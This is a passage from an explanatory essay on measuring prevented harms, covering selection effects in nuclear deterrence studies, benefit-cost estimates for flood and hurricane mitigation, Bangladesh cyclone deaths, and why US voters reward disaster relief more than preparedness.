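Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, argues that better coding would not have solved the problem. A crisis begins only after general deterrence, the standing expectation that a defender will resist, has failed. Researchers then measure immediate deterrence, or whether the defender's new threat stops an attacker who has already decided to start a crisis.

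Leaders who make a threat and then back down usually pay a political price at home. If they expect the defender to fight, those who merely hope for an easy gain will stay out, and only the most determined will begin a crisis. The defender's threat is then highly credible and likely to fail. If they expect the defender to give way, opportunists will start crises too, and many of them will retreat when they meet resistance. Invented numbers show how far this can distort the results:

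| | Defender likely to fight | Defender unlikely to fight |
|---|---|---|
| States that consider attacking | 100 | 100 |
| Stay out of a crisis | 90 | 40 |
| Start a crisis, then back down | 2 | 36 |
| Attack | 8 | 24 |
| Success rate in crises | 20% | 60% |
| Success rate overall | 92% | 76% |

Someone who studied only the crises would conclude that the weaker deterrent worked three times as well. To find the true rates, researchers would have to count the states that considered an attack but stayed out, and these look just like states that never considered one.

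This could explain the dispute. Lebow and Stein discarded cases in which the threats were not very credible, which would have left those in which immediate deterrence was most likely to fail. The success rate they found, at most 20%, is therefore compatible with general deterrence working well, though it doesn't show that it did.

Fearon illustrates the argument with two German decisions. In 1903 Germany used gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts, expecting no resistance from the United States. When Theodore Roosevelt sent a large fleet, Germany agreed to arbitration, although it was doubtful that Roosevelt would have gone to war. In July 1914 the German chancellor thought there was about an even chance that Russia would fight for Serbia, but he supported Austria anyway. Russia's mobilization was a much more credible threat than Roosevelt's, but it failed to deter Germany because the Germans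 had already accepted the risk.

Two well-chosen cases cannot show how common the effect is. Statistical models can allow for it, but they require further assumptions. Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *Unified Theory and Test of Deterrence*, built the sequence of choices into their statistical model because ordinary regression on such choices gives biased results, much as omitting an important variable would.

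### From a factor of 2.7 million to no significant effect

Researchers can avoid some of this selection by studying every pair of states in every year, including pairs that had no crisis. Rauchhaus (2009) did this and found that war was much less likely when both states had nuclear weapons, but that disputes and war were more likely when only one did.

Bell and Miller (2013) repeated an earlier analysis in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation shows the critical necessity of reviewing accepted scientific results* and found a computational error that had exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. The earlier work had implied that pairs of nuclear states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight. A number that large should have been a warning, because ordinary regression can produce one when a group has had no wars. The best-fitting effect is then infinite, and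 the reported figure depends on where the software stops.

In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) used data for 1945 to 2000 and methods they considered more suitable. They found that two nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight a war than other pairs, nor significantly more or less prone to minor clashes. This is a lack of evidence for an effect more than evidence that there is none. Suppose that pairs of states fight one war in every 1,000 years of observation, and that the data contain 700 such years for nuclear pairs. Even if the weapons did nothing, one would expect only 0.7 wars among those pairs, and the chance of seeing none would be about 50%, so a record without wars could not distinguish perfect deterrence from luck.

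Bell and Miller did find more minor conflict when only one state had nuclear weapons, and suggested that such states expand their interests after acquiring them. A later reanalysis, *Does the bomb really embolden?*, traces that result largely to the choices to include every pair of states in the world and to treat them all as comparable. Under other reasonable choices, the emboldening effect weakened but a deterrent effect remained. The three analyses therefore reached different conclusions from similar records.

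### Threats meant to force a change

A state can also use a threat to make another state do something, such as withdraw its troops. Strategists call this compellence, to distinguish it from deterrence. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied more than 200 such threats from 1918 to 2001 and found that those made by nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those made by other states. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their later book, gives the success rates as 20% for nuclear states and 32% for others. The 20% comes from only ten successes in about 50 threats, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

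Success rates also don't measure how much a state demanded. A blog post on Duck of Minerva imagines a strong state that demands 90% of a disputed good and a weak one that demands 30%. If each succeeds half the time, their success rates are equal, although the strong state gains three times as much. Nuclear states could likewise be making larger demands. Reviewers in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* add that ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could bias the comparison. They also say that some results may depend on arbitrary decisions, such as which side counts as the challenger in the Cuban missile crisis.

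Having more warheads than an opponent may not help a state win crises. Matthew Kroenig reported in 2013 that the side with nuclear superiority tended to win them. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, kept Kroenig's classification of every case and found that his result was no longer statistically significant once they calculated its uncertainty correctly.

Downes and Glaser renew Fearon's objection in a June 2026 article, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*. They separate crises that states could have stayed out of from threats that took the target by surprise. States that choose to enter a crisis tend to be evenly matched in commitment and strength, so their arsenals don't predict the winner. A target taken by surprise had no chance to stay out, so an advantage in nuclear weapons should matter more. In a 2024 draft, *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes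 and Glaser put the overall success rate at 30% and thought the successes generally fitted this pattern. All this work concerns compellence, however, and weapons that are useless for taking things from other states may be very good at protecting what a state already has.

### What defenders reply, and what the archives show

Critics of deterrence often cite attacks on nuclear powers. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons, and Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973. Freedman, who wrote the official British history of the Falklands War, replies that these were not failures of deterrence, because nobody had tried to deter the attacks. The Argentine junta had assumed in its planning that Britain would not respond militarily, and Britain had not realized it needed to threaten a response.

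Freedman would ask instead whether nuclear weapons prevented some wars or kept them limited, which is the right question. One example is the 2002 confrontation between India and Pakistan, when both stepped back as they saw where it might lead. Such cases are much easier to name than to prove. The same questions apply to them as to the NSA's 54 cases, including whether another tool, here conventional forces, would have been enough.

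Leaders' papers and memoirs contain good evidence of caution, though it doesn't always point to nuclear weapons as the cause. Nikita Khrushchev wrote that Soviet leaders had "always considered war to be against our own interests". Mueller cites evidence that in the Cuban crisis Khrushchev's memories of the two world wars influenced him as much as the prospect of nuclear destruction. When some Americans proposed an atomic attack on the Soviet Union before it could build up its own arsenal, General Omar Bradley called the idea folly. He feared that the Soviet army would respond by invading Western Europe and start another war like the Second World War.

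Leaders can also be wrong about what their threats achieved. President Truman believed that a nuclear threat had driven Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946, and President Eisenhower thought another had brought China to serious talks over Korea in 1953. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, later concluded that neither threat had been communicated very well, and that the Iranian government's maneuvers had mattered more in the first case and Stalin's death in the second.

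Gavin found a similar gap between public statements and government records. In 1962 the Kennedy administration announced a strategy of "flexible response", which called for stronger conventional forces and more limited nuclear options. The archives show that Kennedy and his advisers were often eager to bring troops home from Europe, and that the war plans remained about as rigid as before. Gavin thinks the strategy was meant at least partly to reassure West Germany so that it would not build its own bomb. A researcher who took the announcement at face value would have misread both the threat and its purpose. Gavin concludes that nobody really knows why there has been no thermonuclear war. He finds this unsurprising, since historians with millions of pages of documents still disagree about what caused World War I.

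### Ukraine, Kashmir and wars by proxy

Russia's war in Ukraine has given both sides new evidence. Before the full-scale invasion, Freedman had already noted that Russia attacked Georgia and Ukraine but only made threatening noises toward Estonia, a NATO member. This difference is consistent with nuclear deterrence, but also with deterrence by NATO's conventional forces, which protect the same countries.

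Some commentators explained Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine by the stability-instability paradox, the idea that a nuclear stalemate makes smaller wars safer to start. Bailo and Goldsmith (2022), in *Ignore the Paradox*, considered the evidence for it flimsy. In their own study of cases from 1954 to 2010, only the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan fitted the paradox, and experts disagree about that case. They still expected nuclear deterrence to hold between Russia and NATO, since two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war. As evidence, that record has the same limits as the 81 years without nuclear war.

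Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, think earlier results were mixed because researchers had overlooked indirect conflict, in which states fight through others. Using a new measure of it, they found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict. Nuclear weapons appear to have displaced some wars from the great powers' own territory to other countries. But according to Mueller, the Soviet Union preferred subversion and guerrilla war before anyone had nuclear weapons, so it might have fought through proxies anyway.

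In May 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft for four days and then agreed to a ceasefire. Both supporters and critics of deterrence can cite this conflict, since the fighting stopped quickly but nuclear weapons had not prevented it. Researchers can't tell which side is right without knowing what each government had planned to do next and why it held back, and the records that would show this are likely to stay secret for decades.

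Theory does not settle how much safety the danger of escalation provides. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* finds, in a formal model, that the risk of an accidental nuclear exchange may require states to keep larger conventional forces, not smaller ones as one might expect, because these forces affect how long a war lasts and therefore how likely such an accident is.

### What analysts can put numbers on

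The American researcher Martin Hellman urged scientific bodies to estimate how often nuclear deterrence should be expected to fail. According to Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory, his proposal eventually led Congress to require a study. The resulting National Academies report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), did not give a failure rate. The committee concluded that there was little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war, and that for some parts of the problem analysts often have only expert judgment. It could not say whether the overall risk was rising or falling, but it thought new technologies and more nuclear rivals had increased the uncertainty.

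The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) describes how analysts can divide a route to war into steps and estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it. Analysts can also use Bayes' rule to revise these estimates after a false alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of a serious crisis each year, that 5% of crises lead to fighting between nuclear powers, and that 10% of such fights lead to nuclear use. The yearly chance of nuclear war by this route is then 0.05%. If each of the three numbers could be three times too high or too low, the yearly chance could be anywhere from about 0.002% to 1.35%.

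Policies can still be compared despite this uncertainty. If a hotline between leaders halved the share of crises that led to fighting and changed nothing else, it would halve the risk of nuclear war by this route, whatever the other two numbers were. The committee therefore thought that relative risks may be more useful to decision-makers than absolute ones.

This approach works for a hotline because a hotline affects one step. It helps much less in judging nuclear deterrence as a whole, because nuclear weapons may make crises and fighting rarer but also make the last step possible. Knowing whether the world is safer with them requires the absolute chance of each kind of war, with and without them, and an estimate of how much worse a nuclear war would be.

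## Flood, storm and earthquake protection: estimating the damage that did not happen

Rivers flood often, so evaluators of flood protection have a record of how often the harm occurs, which researchers on nuclear deterrence lack. A flood also reaches protected and unprotected houses on the same day, so evaluators can compare them directly. And floods don't adapt to defenses, whereas a hijacker might respond to them by choosing another target. Evaluators can therefore estimate the effect of mitigation (work done before a disaster to reduce its damage) with much more confidence than the effect of an airport checkpoint. Earthquakes don't adapt to defenses either, but a large one may strike a given city only once in several generations, so evaluators depend more on models.

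### What raising one house saves

As with the border rule, the avoided loss is the expected damage without the measure minus the expected damage with it. The flood heights and building costs in this example come from the National Institute of Building Sciences' study *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019). The damage figures are invented and include ruined belongings and the cost of staying elsewhere.

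A one-story, 1,500-square-foot house has its floor at the height of a flood that has a 10% chance of occurring each year. The owner raises the house by five feet, which puts the floor one foot above the height of a flood that has a 1% chance each year.

| Yearly chance of a flood at least this high | Water above the old floor | Damage if not raised | Water above the new floor | Damage if raised |
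|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 feet | $30,000 | None | $0 |
| 2% | 2.8 feet | $130,000 | None | $0 |
| 1% | 4.0 feet | $160,000 | None | $0 |
| 0.2% | 6.8 feet | $200,000 | 1.8 feet | $100,000 |

The expected annual damage from floods between two of these heights is the chance of such a flood in a given year times the average of the damage at the two heights. Between the 10% and 2% floods, the chance is 8% and the average damage is $80,000, which gives $6,400 a year. The next two ranges add $1,450 and $1,440, and floods beyond the last row add about $400. The total is $9,690 a year for the original house and $600 for the raised house, so raising it reduces the expected damage by $9,090 a year.

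Savings in the distant future are worth less than savings today. At a discount rate r, the present value of $1 a year for T years is

(1 − (1 + r)^−T) / r

The institute assumes that a raised house lasts another 30 years and uses a rate of 2.2%, roughly the government's cost of borrowing after inflation. The formula then gives 21.8, so the savings are worth about $198,000. Raising a house on a concrete slab costs about $101 per square foot, or $151,500 for this house. Dividing the savings by the cost gives a benefit-cost ratio of about 1.3.

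At a discount rate of 7%, the benefit-cost ratio falls to 0.74, so the work costs more than it saves. If the house had originally stood two feet higher, the ratio would be only about 0.6 even at a discount rate of 2.2%. About 70% of the saving comes from floods with an annual chance between 10% and 2%, which are common enough for river records to show how often they happen.

The damage a program prevents depends heavily on how low the houses it protects stand, so choosing the right houses is important. GAO reported in 2026 that properties with two or more losses had received 48% of all federal flood insurance claims by value, while the repeatedly flooded properties that still lack protection make up about 2.5% of policies. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has paid for the purchase of 69,415 flood-prone properties, about 72.5% of those it has protected since 1989.

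The National Institute of Building Sciences assumed that owners and agencies undertake only cost-effective projects, but whether they do is part of what an evaluation should find out. The institute first estimated a benefit-cost ratio of about 2.0 for buying and removing flood-prone houses, which seemed too low compared with earlier studies of grants. It then excluded houses whose purchase would not be cost-effective at a 7% discount rate, and the ratio (still calculated at 2.2%) rose to 6.2. The same kind of adjustment raised the ratio for elevating houses from 1.4 to 1.9.

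### From 4 to 1 to 6 to 1

The best-known benefit-cost ratios come from two studies of federal grants. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* of 2005 estimated that $3.5 billion in FEMA grants made between 1993 and 2003 would save society $14 billion, or $4 per dollar. The 2019 edition covered 23 years of grants from three agencies and estimated a cost of $27.4 billion and a benefit of $157.9 billion, or about $6 per dollar. The benefit per dollar was about $7 for river floods, $5 for wind, and $3 each for earthquakes and wildfires.

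Grant records supplied the costs and most of the locations, but the benefits are almost entirely simulated. For floods, the institute chose five projects that had bought or demolished homes and used FEMA's computer model, Hazus, to estimate losses from floods of five sizes, with and without the purchases. The institute did not count what later floods did to the neighborhoods.

The five projects' benefit-cost ratios were 1.4, 2.3, 9.6, 9.6 and 12.5. The institute applied their average, about 7, to all $11.5 billion of flood grants. With so few projects, the 95% confidence interval for that average runs from roughly 1 to 13. A simple average also gives a $490,000 project in Wisconsin the same weight as a $4.2 million one in Georgia. Dividing the five projects' total benefit by their total cost gives 5.5, which would lower the overall ratio for federal grants from about 6 to about 5. Which average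 is better depends on how the institute drew the sample.

The simulated savings also look high. According to the grant records, the five projects removed 62 homes at an average cost of $156,000 per home. The simulated avoided losses come to about $850,000 per home, equivalent to $23,000 a year for 75 years. That is two and a half times the saving for the house in the example, where water already reached the floor one year in ten. In the Wisconsin project, which had the highest ratio, eight of the nine homes were manufactured homes. Replacing an average manufactured home costs about $62,000 by the study's own figures, yet the project's avoided losses come to almost $690,000 per home.

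Injuries matter even more to the overall ratio. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2019), a fact sheet on the grants, attributes $68 billion of the benefit to preventing about 600 deaths, a million nonfatal injuries and 4,000 cases of post-traumatic stress disorder. At the institute's value of $9.5 million per life, the deaths account for less than $6 billion. Nearly all the rest must come from the injuries, and perhaps nine in ten of those would not need hospital treatment. Without the injuries and stress disorder cases, the overall ratio would be about 3.5.

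Changes in method explain much of the rise since 2005. The institute now counts benefits over 75 years instead of 50, which raises them by about 21%. The ratio for earthquake grants rose from 1.5 to 2.6, but it would have been 1.43 if the institute had kept the 50-year period and left out a new benefit, the value of keeping hospitals, fire stations and other services running. Reduced property damage alone did not cover the cost of the earthquake projects.

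The institute published tests of its assumptions for designs that exceed building codes. The benefit-cost ratio for raising new coastal homes above the required height was 7.3 at a discount rate of 2.2% and 3.4 at 7%. Raising or lowering the assumed wave height by a quarter gave ratios between 5.3 and 9.1. The institute thought further tests of this kind unnecessary for the grants, partly because the results resembled those of the 2005 study. This similarity is weak reassurance because both studies relied on models and could share the same errors.

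People often use these ratios more widely than the evidence allows. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Data Highlight State-by-State Benefits of Federal Natural Disaster Mitigation Grants* (2019) gives savings of just over $3 per dollar in California and nearly $7 in Kansas. For floods alone, however, the state figures ranged only from $6.30 to $6.70, although the five sampled projects ranged from $1.40 to $12.50. The differences between states therefore probably reflect each state's mix of hazards more than how well its projects work. The institute complained that people had used its 4 to 1 figure to justify every kind of mitigation. More recently, The Invading Sea (2025), a Florida environmental news site, applied a figure of $4–$6 per dollar to home purchases.

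### Insurance claims after Florida's building code

After Hurricane Andrew in 1992 exposed decades of poor construction, Florida adopted one of the strictest building codes in the country. Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018), in *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, used ten years of insurance payouts and found that the code reduced windstorm losses by up to 72%. They estimated that it saved $6 for each dollar it added to construction costs and paid for itself in about eight years. An earlier version of the paper estimated $5 and ten years.

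The design compares homes built before and after the code took effect. Both groups went through the seven hurricanes that struck Florida between 2001 and 2010, four of which were category three or higher. BRINK's *Building for Disaster*, an article about the research, gives a lower figure of 53% less damage for the newer homes. That is still a large effect, and measuring it did not require guessing how often hurricanes would come. The payback period does depend on that frequency.

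The main problem with this comparison is that homes built under the code are also newer. A roof from 2003 will probably survive a storm better than one from 1983, whatever the law required. Comparing homes built just before the code with homes built just after it reduces this problem. Builders may also have improved their work after Andrew without waiting for the new rules, which would make the code look less effective than it was. Czajkowski, Simmons and Done (2017), in *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation*, stress that the reduction in risk also depends on how strictly local officials enforce the code.

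Florida's 6 to 1 ratio and the 6 to 1 ratio for federal grants cover different kinds of loss. Czajkowski, Simmons and Done point out in *Building for Disaster* that the Florida estimate counts only property damage, so adding deaths and injuries would raise it. The institute's ratio for grants includes deaths and injuries, and would fall to about 3.3 to 1 without them.

### Checking a project after the flood

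FEMA's *Loss Avoidance Studies* also estimate, after a disaster, how much damage individual completed projects prevented, in places such as three flood-prone counties in Wisconsin and Broward County in Florida. After a real flood, investigators no longer have to assume its probability or height, but they still have to estimate how much damage the water would have done to a house if the project had not removed it or raised it five feet.

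Such studies give a biased picture of the average project because they cover only places where a disaster happened. If the 1% flood came the year after the owner raised the example house, the work would have prevented $160,000 in damage and already paid for itself. But about three in four such houses would go 30 years without a flood that high. An evaluator who studied only the other quarter would greatly overstate the average return. In its 2005 study, the National Institute of Building Sciences called for statistically based data collection after disasters to check whether mitigation performs as expected.

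### Comparing counties that spent more with counties that spent less

Economists have tried to measure the effect of mitigation using county-level losses. The main difficulty is that counties often receive grants because they have just suffered a disaster. A county hit by a flood that comes once in 50 years has a 90% chance of avoiding another that large over the next five years, however it spends the grant. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the drop in losses to the grant.

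*Public Investment in Hazard Mitigation* (Petkov, 2021) matched counties that had similar economies, populations and weather risk but spent different amounts on mitigation. The study covers 904 coastal counties from 2000 to 2020. It estimates each county's risk from past disasters and the location of its buildings, and includes projects that counties paid for themselves. A dollar of spending reduced losses by $1.13 over five years and by nearly $3 over 20.

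Petkov considers this surprisingly close to the engineering estimates, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. If the savings in the institute's 2019 study arrive evenly over 75 years, about $2.50 of the $6 arrives in the first 20. Without deaths, injuries and trauma, which Petkov's loss data do not cover, the $2.50 falls to about $1.40, half Petkov's figure. Some of Petkov's detailed results are also hard to believe. Federal projects in high-risk counties appear to save $57 per dollar spent, yet additional spending from all sources does not reduce losses in those counties.

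Earlier studies of US counties also disagree. Petkov cites estimates from $1.15 to $7 saved per dollar spent. The highest is from Healy and Malhotra, whose better-known figure of $15 includes savings in later years. Some of the disagreement may come from the studies' loss database, which divides a storm's losses equally among the counties in a forecast zone, so a county that escaped damage can appear to have lost as much as its neighbor.

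Petkov instead used insurance claims and federal disaster aid records, which have a different weakness. Waters, Best and colleagues (2024) found that counties with more administrative capacity are more likely to receive aid and have more of their damage covered. A well-run county may therefore seem to lose more because its staff file more applications. If such counties also spend more on mitigation, Petkov's method would understate the benefit of that spending. But capable officials may also enforce building rules better, which would make the spending look more effective than it was.

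Miao and Davlasheridze (2024) followed more than 1,800 counties from 2000 to 2019 and found that the largest reduction in later flood damage came from grants for emergency management, not from construction projects. Planning may be that valuable, but a county that hires a good emergency manager may both win more grants and reduce its flood damage in other ways. The study's method accounts for differences between counties that stay constant over time, but not for changes like this.

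Studies of single projects can find much lower returns. Petkov cites a $261 million dune system that saved the government $46 million after Hurricane Sandy, or about 18 cents per dollar spent. That figure covers only the government's costs from one storm, so it is a poor guide to the dunes' lifetime value. Prices of houses behind the dunes implied a benefit of 65 cents per dollar.

### New building behind defenses

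Developers adapt to levees, and what they build can offset the protection. Suppose a levee protects 1,000 homes and cuts their yearly chance of flooding from 2% to 0.5%. The average number of homes flooded per year falls from 20 to 5. If the land then seems safe and builders add 3,000 homes that they would otherwise have put on higher ground, the average returns to 20, and a flood that overtops the levee reaches 4,000 homes instead of 1,000.

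An engineering study that compares the same buildings with and without the levee would miss losses from new development that the levee attracts. Total losses for the county would include them, but studies that divide losses by the size of the local economy, as Petkov does, may understate them because new development also makes the economy larger. These extra losses reduce the savings that the levee's supporters can claim, although people also gain something from living near the river. Buying homes avoids the problem if the land stays open, and raising one house gives nobody else a reason to move in.

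### Cyclone deaths in Bangladesh

Bangladesh has one of the longest records of preparing for a single hazard, cyclones. In 1970 it had 42 cyclone shelters. By 2021 it had more than 12,000, according to RedR UK, a charity that trains relief workers. The country also built a warning system and a large force of volunteers who help people evacuate. Death counts vary, especially for the earlier storms.

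| Year | Cyclone | Approximate deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Bhola | 500,000 |
| 1985 | Unnamed | 11,000 |
| 1991 | Gorky | 139,000 |
| 2007 | Sidr | 3,400 to 4,500 |
| 2020 | Amphan | 26 |

A fair comparison of death tolls needs storms of similar strength. Comparing 1970 with 1985 might have made the problem look nearly solved, but another 139,000 people died in 1991. ICCCAD's *50 years of cyclone preparedness success in saving lives but not livelihood* gives wind speeds of 222 kilometers an hour for Bhola and 260 for Gorky, and describes Sidr as similar to Gorky. Deaths fell by about 97% from Gorky to Sidr, even though the coastal population had grown, which should have pushed deaths up.

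Storms with similar wind speeds can differ in other ways, such as the height of the sea and where they come ashore. Bishop Grosseteste University's *BGU lecturers suggest improved disaster risk reduction policy for Bangladesh* reports that since 1991 every severe cyclone has landed either on the Sundarbans, a coastal mangrove forest, or about 90 to 100 kilometers west of Bangladesh's border. Gorky struck the crowded coast around Chittagong. Amphan came ashore in India, so its low death toll is much weaker evidence for the shelters than Sidr's.

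Location alone probably can't explain the 35-fold fall in deaths between Gorky and Sidr. Even if landing near the forest made Sidr five times less deadly, something else reduced deaths by a factor of seven. Warnings and shelters are the most likely causes, but sturdier houses and better roads may have helped too. Siddik, Rahman and Sajib (2024), in *The Human Cost of Decadal Cyclones in Bangladesh*, credit warnings, preparedness programs, shelters and tree planting for the 99% fall in deaths between Bhola and Sidr, but comparing national totals can't show how much each contributed. Researchers could learn more by comparing villages that the same cyclone hit equally hard, some with a shelter within walking distance and others without one.

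## Disaster spending and elections: who gets credit for prevention?

By most estimates, flood and storm protection saves more than it costs, though estimates of how much more vary. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparing for disasters, a ratio of about 16 to 1. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) blame this partly on voters, who in the paper's data reward presidents for relief but not for preparedness.

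### What relief and preparedness did to the vote

Healy and Malhotra combined data on election results, federal spending and disaster damage for the country's 3,141 counties, covering the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They left out Alaska, which does not report votes by county. They counted spending after a disaster as relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, grants to families and money for towns to clear debris. Preparedness spending covered flood-control works, beach protection, mitigation grants and training for firefighters and emergency managers. They excluded a large program of firefighting grants that grew after September 2001, because most of it concerned terrorism, but including it barely changed the results.

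Their main equation was

vote share = county effect + year effect + β1 × damage + β2 × relief + β3 × preparedness + β4 × previous vote share + error

Vote share is the percentage of the vote won by the president's party. The county effect accounts for whatever stays the same about a county, such as its exposure to hurricanes. The year effect accounts for whatever affects the whole country in one election, such as the state of the economy. The equation therefore tests whether the president's party did unusually well in a county that had received unusually large sums in the previous three years. Because a few counties receive very large amounts, spending enters the equation as the natural logarithm of one plus dollars per person.

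The estimated coefficient for relief was 0.454, so raising relief from $1 to $10 per person would add 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points, to the vote share. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief.

The estimate for preparedness was −0.136, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.34 to 0.07. This means the same tenfold increase would change the vote by between −0.58 and +0.12 points. The interval rules out a reward close to the one for relief, so this is much better evidence of no effect than most null results in counterterrorism.

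The relief result is less secure because administrations choose where the money goes. Counties received 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote that the president's party had won there at the last election. Healy and Malhotra control for the previous vote, but a president who sent relief to places where support was already growing would produce the same pattern.

### How they got from 0.105% to $15

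To estimate the value of preparedness, Healy and Malhotra related each county's disaster damage to its preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. They also controlled for past damage, since counties often receive money after a disaster and then have a quieter few years anyway. The rest is arithmetic:

- A 1% increase in preparedness spending reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%.
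- Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so 0.105% of it is about $49.4 million.
- Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so 1% of it is $6.7 million.
- Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar in one cycle.

For later cycles they assumed that interest is 4% a year and that the works lose 6% of their effect each year. Over four years, these two assumptions shrink the benefit by a factor of 1.04^4 × 1.06^4, or about 1.48. Adding up all future cycles gives 7.37/(1.48 − 1), or about $15.

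Neither figure is precise. The confidence interval for the 0.105% implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for one cycle and $3 to $27 in all. The $7.37 is also probably too high. The calculation applies the percentage to all disaster damage in the country, but 65% of the county records for single election cycles show no preparedness spending, and a 1% increase on zero adds no money and so prevents no damage.

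The argument about voters would hold even if the return on prevention spending were much lower. Healy and Malhotra estimate that spending another $1 per person, or $291 million in total, would have brought a net gain of $4.07 billion. At the bottom of the range, the gain would still be over $600 million, provided that additional projects were as good as earlier ones. They concede that additional projects would probably be somewhat worse, because governments tend to start with the most urgent.

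### Five possible reasons

Healy and Malhotra list five reasons why voters might reward relief and ignore preparedness, and they could test most of them at least partly.

| Possible reason | What they checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Voters prefer money in their own hands to shared benefits | Payments to individuals separately from money for public purposes | Only relief paid to individuals won votes |
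| Few people notice preparation, and the news covers rescues | Whether bigger projects won votes | They did not; there were no data on news coverage |
| The benefits arrive after the president has left office | Projects started and finished within one term | These won no votes either |
| Nobody can see what the damage would have been otherwise | No direct test | |
| Voters are shortsighted | Spending in the last year against spending over three years | Similar effects |

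These tests rule out less than they seem to. A levee built within one presidential term may not face a serious flood for decades, so its benefit can still come too late for the president who paid for it. The test for shortsightedness shows that voters remember a payment for three years, but not that they care about a flood 20 years away.

The missing counterfactual is the explanation most relevant to judging non-events, but it doesn't account for every result in the table. People can see debris being cleared after a hurricane and appreciate it without imagining what would have happened otherwise. Yet the estimated effect of this kind of shared relief on the vote was close to zero. Part of the difference in how voters respond may therefore depend on whether money goes to individuals or to public works, rather than on whether it pays for relief or prevention. Only 0.4% of preparedness money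 went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward a president who paid to raise their houses.

### What people say when asked

Healy and Malhotra observed votes, not opinions. Later researchers asked people directly and found considerable support for prevention.

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparation. Bechtel and Mannino also described a river that floods once every ten years and a dam that would reduce the damage by about $20 million, at a randomly assigned cost of $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. More than 60% of respondents supported building it. Their support was reasonable, since the dam would save about $2 million a year on average and even the most expensive version would recover its cost in about seven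 years, before discounting.

When Bechtel and Mannino varied what they told people about the costs and effectiveness of disaster preparation, support for it moved in the expected direction among both Democrats and Republicans. Living through a disaster did not make people more willing to pay for preparation, whether the researchers measured exposure by respondents' own accounts or by records of where disasters had struck. This suggests that people who have been through a flood learn that floods are bad without learning how much a dam would have helped.

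Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) told people what their state spent on preparedness and relief and how much damage it had suffered. On average, respondents wanted about six times as much spending on both. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief on the study, adds that state legislators were more willing to spend on relief because they thought the public cared more about it. However, it is easy to want more of everything, so the survey answers are weak evidence of what people would give up for either kind of spending.

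In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, a paper posted at Princeton, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked people to choose between disaster prevention and relief. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the opposite. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Hearing arguments for relief modestly weakened support for prevention, from 0.80 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and arguments for prevention weakened support for relief by about as much.

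Survey respondents also considered hypothetical governors running for re-election, and they rewarded higher spending on prevention even more than higher spending on relief. Outside the survey, ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

The survey questions somewhat favored prevention. Gilens and colleagues defined it for respondents as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which implies that the spending works, but voters can't be sure that a proposed levee will work. The ballot measures may also be a favorable sample, because politicians and campaigners tend to propose measures they expect to pass. Still, these flaws are unlikely to explain a margin of 69% to 20%, which makes it hard to believe that Americans don't value prevention.

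### How support fails to become votes

Both sets of findings can be true. Survey respondents know about the imaginary governor's spending because the researchers tell them about it. Real voters have to hear about a project, connect it with the president and care enough to change their intended vote, whereas a family that receives a relief check already knows about the spending. Suppose that one voter in 20 hears about a county's new flood works, a third of those credit the president's party, and one in 20 of these switches to it. The party gains 1/20 × 1/3 × 1/20 of the vote, or 0.08 percentage points. Healy and Malhotra could not have distinguished a gain that small from zero with their data, even if every voter in the county approved of the works.

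A ballot measure removes most of these steps because voters decide on the project directly. Local elections may remove some of them. Gilens and colleagues cite a survey from a large city that flooded shortly before a mayoral election. Most residents had an opinion on whether government policies had left their neighborhood better or worse prepared, and those opinions were related to opposition to the mayor.

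If legislators wrongly believe that voters care only about relief, they have little reason to publicize prevention, so voters hear less about it and the belief persists. FEMA's Project Impact did publicize prevention. In the late 1990s it gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote was 1.9 points more favorable to the party in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this only as a hint, because FEMA chose the communities and the analysis could not control for other differences. The Bush administration cancelled Project Impact in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle whose damage the program was later credited with limiting.

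### Credit and blame inside organizations

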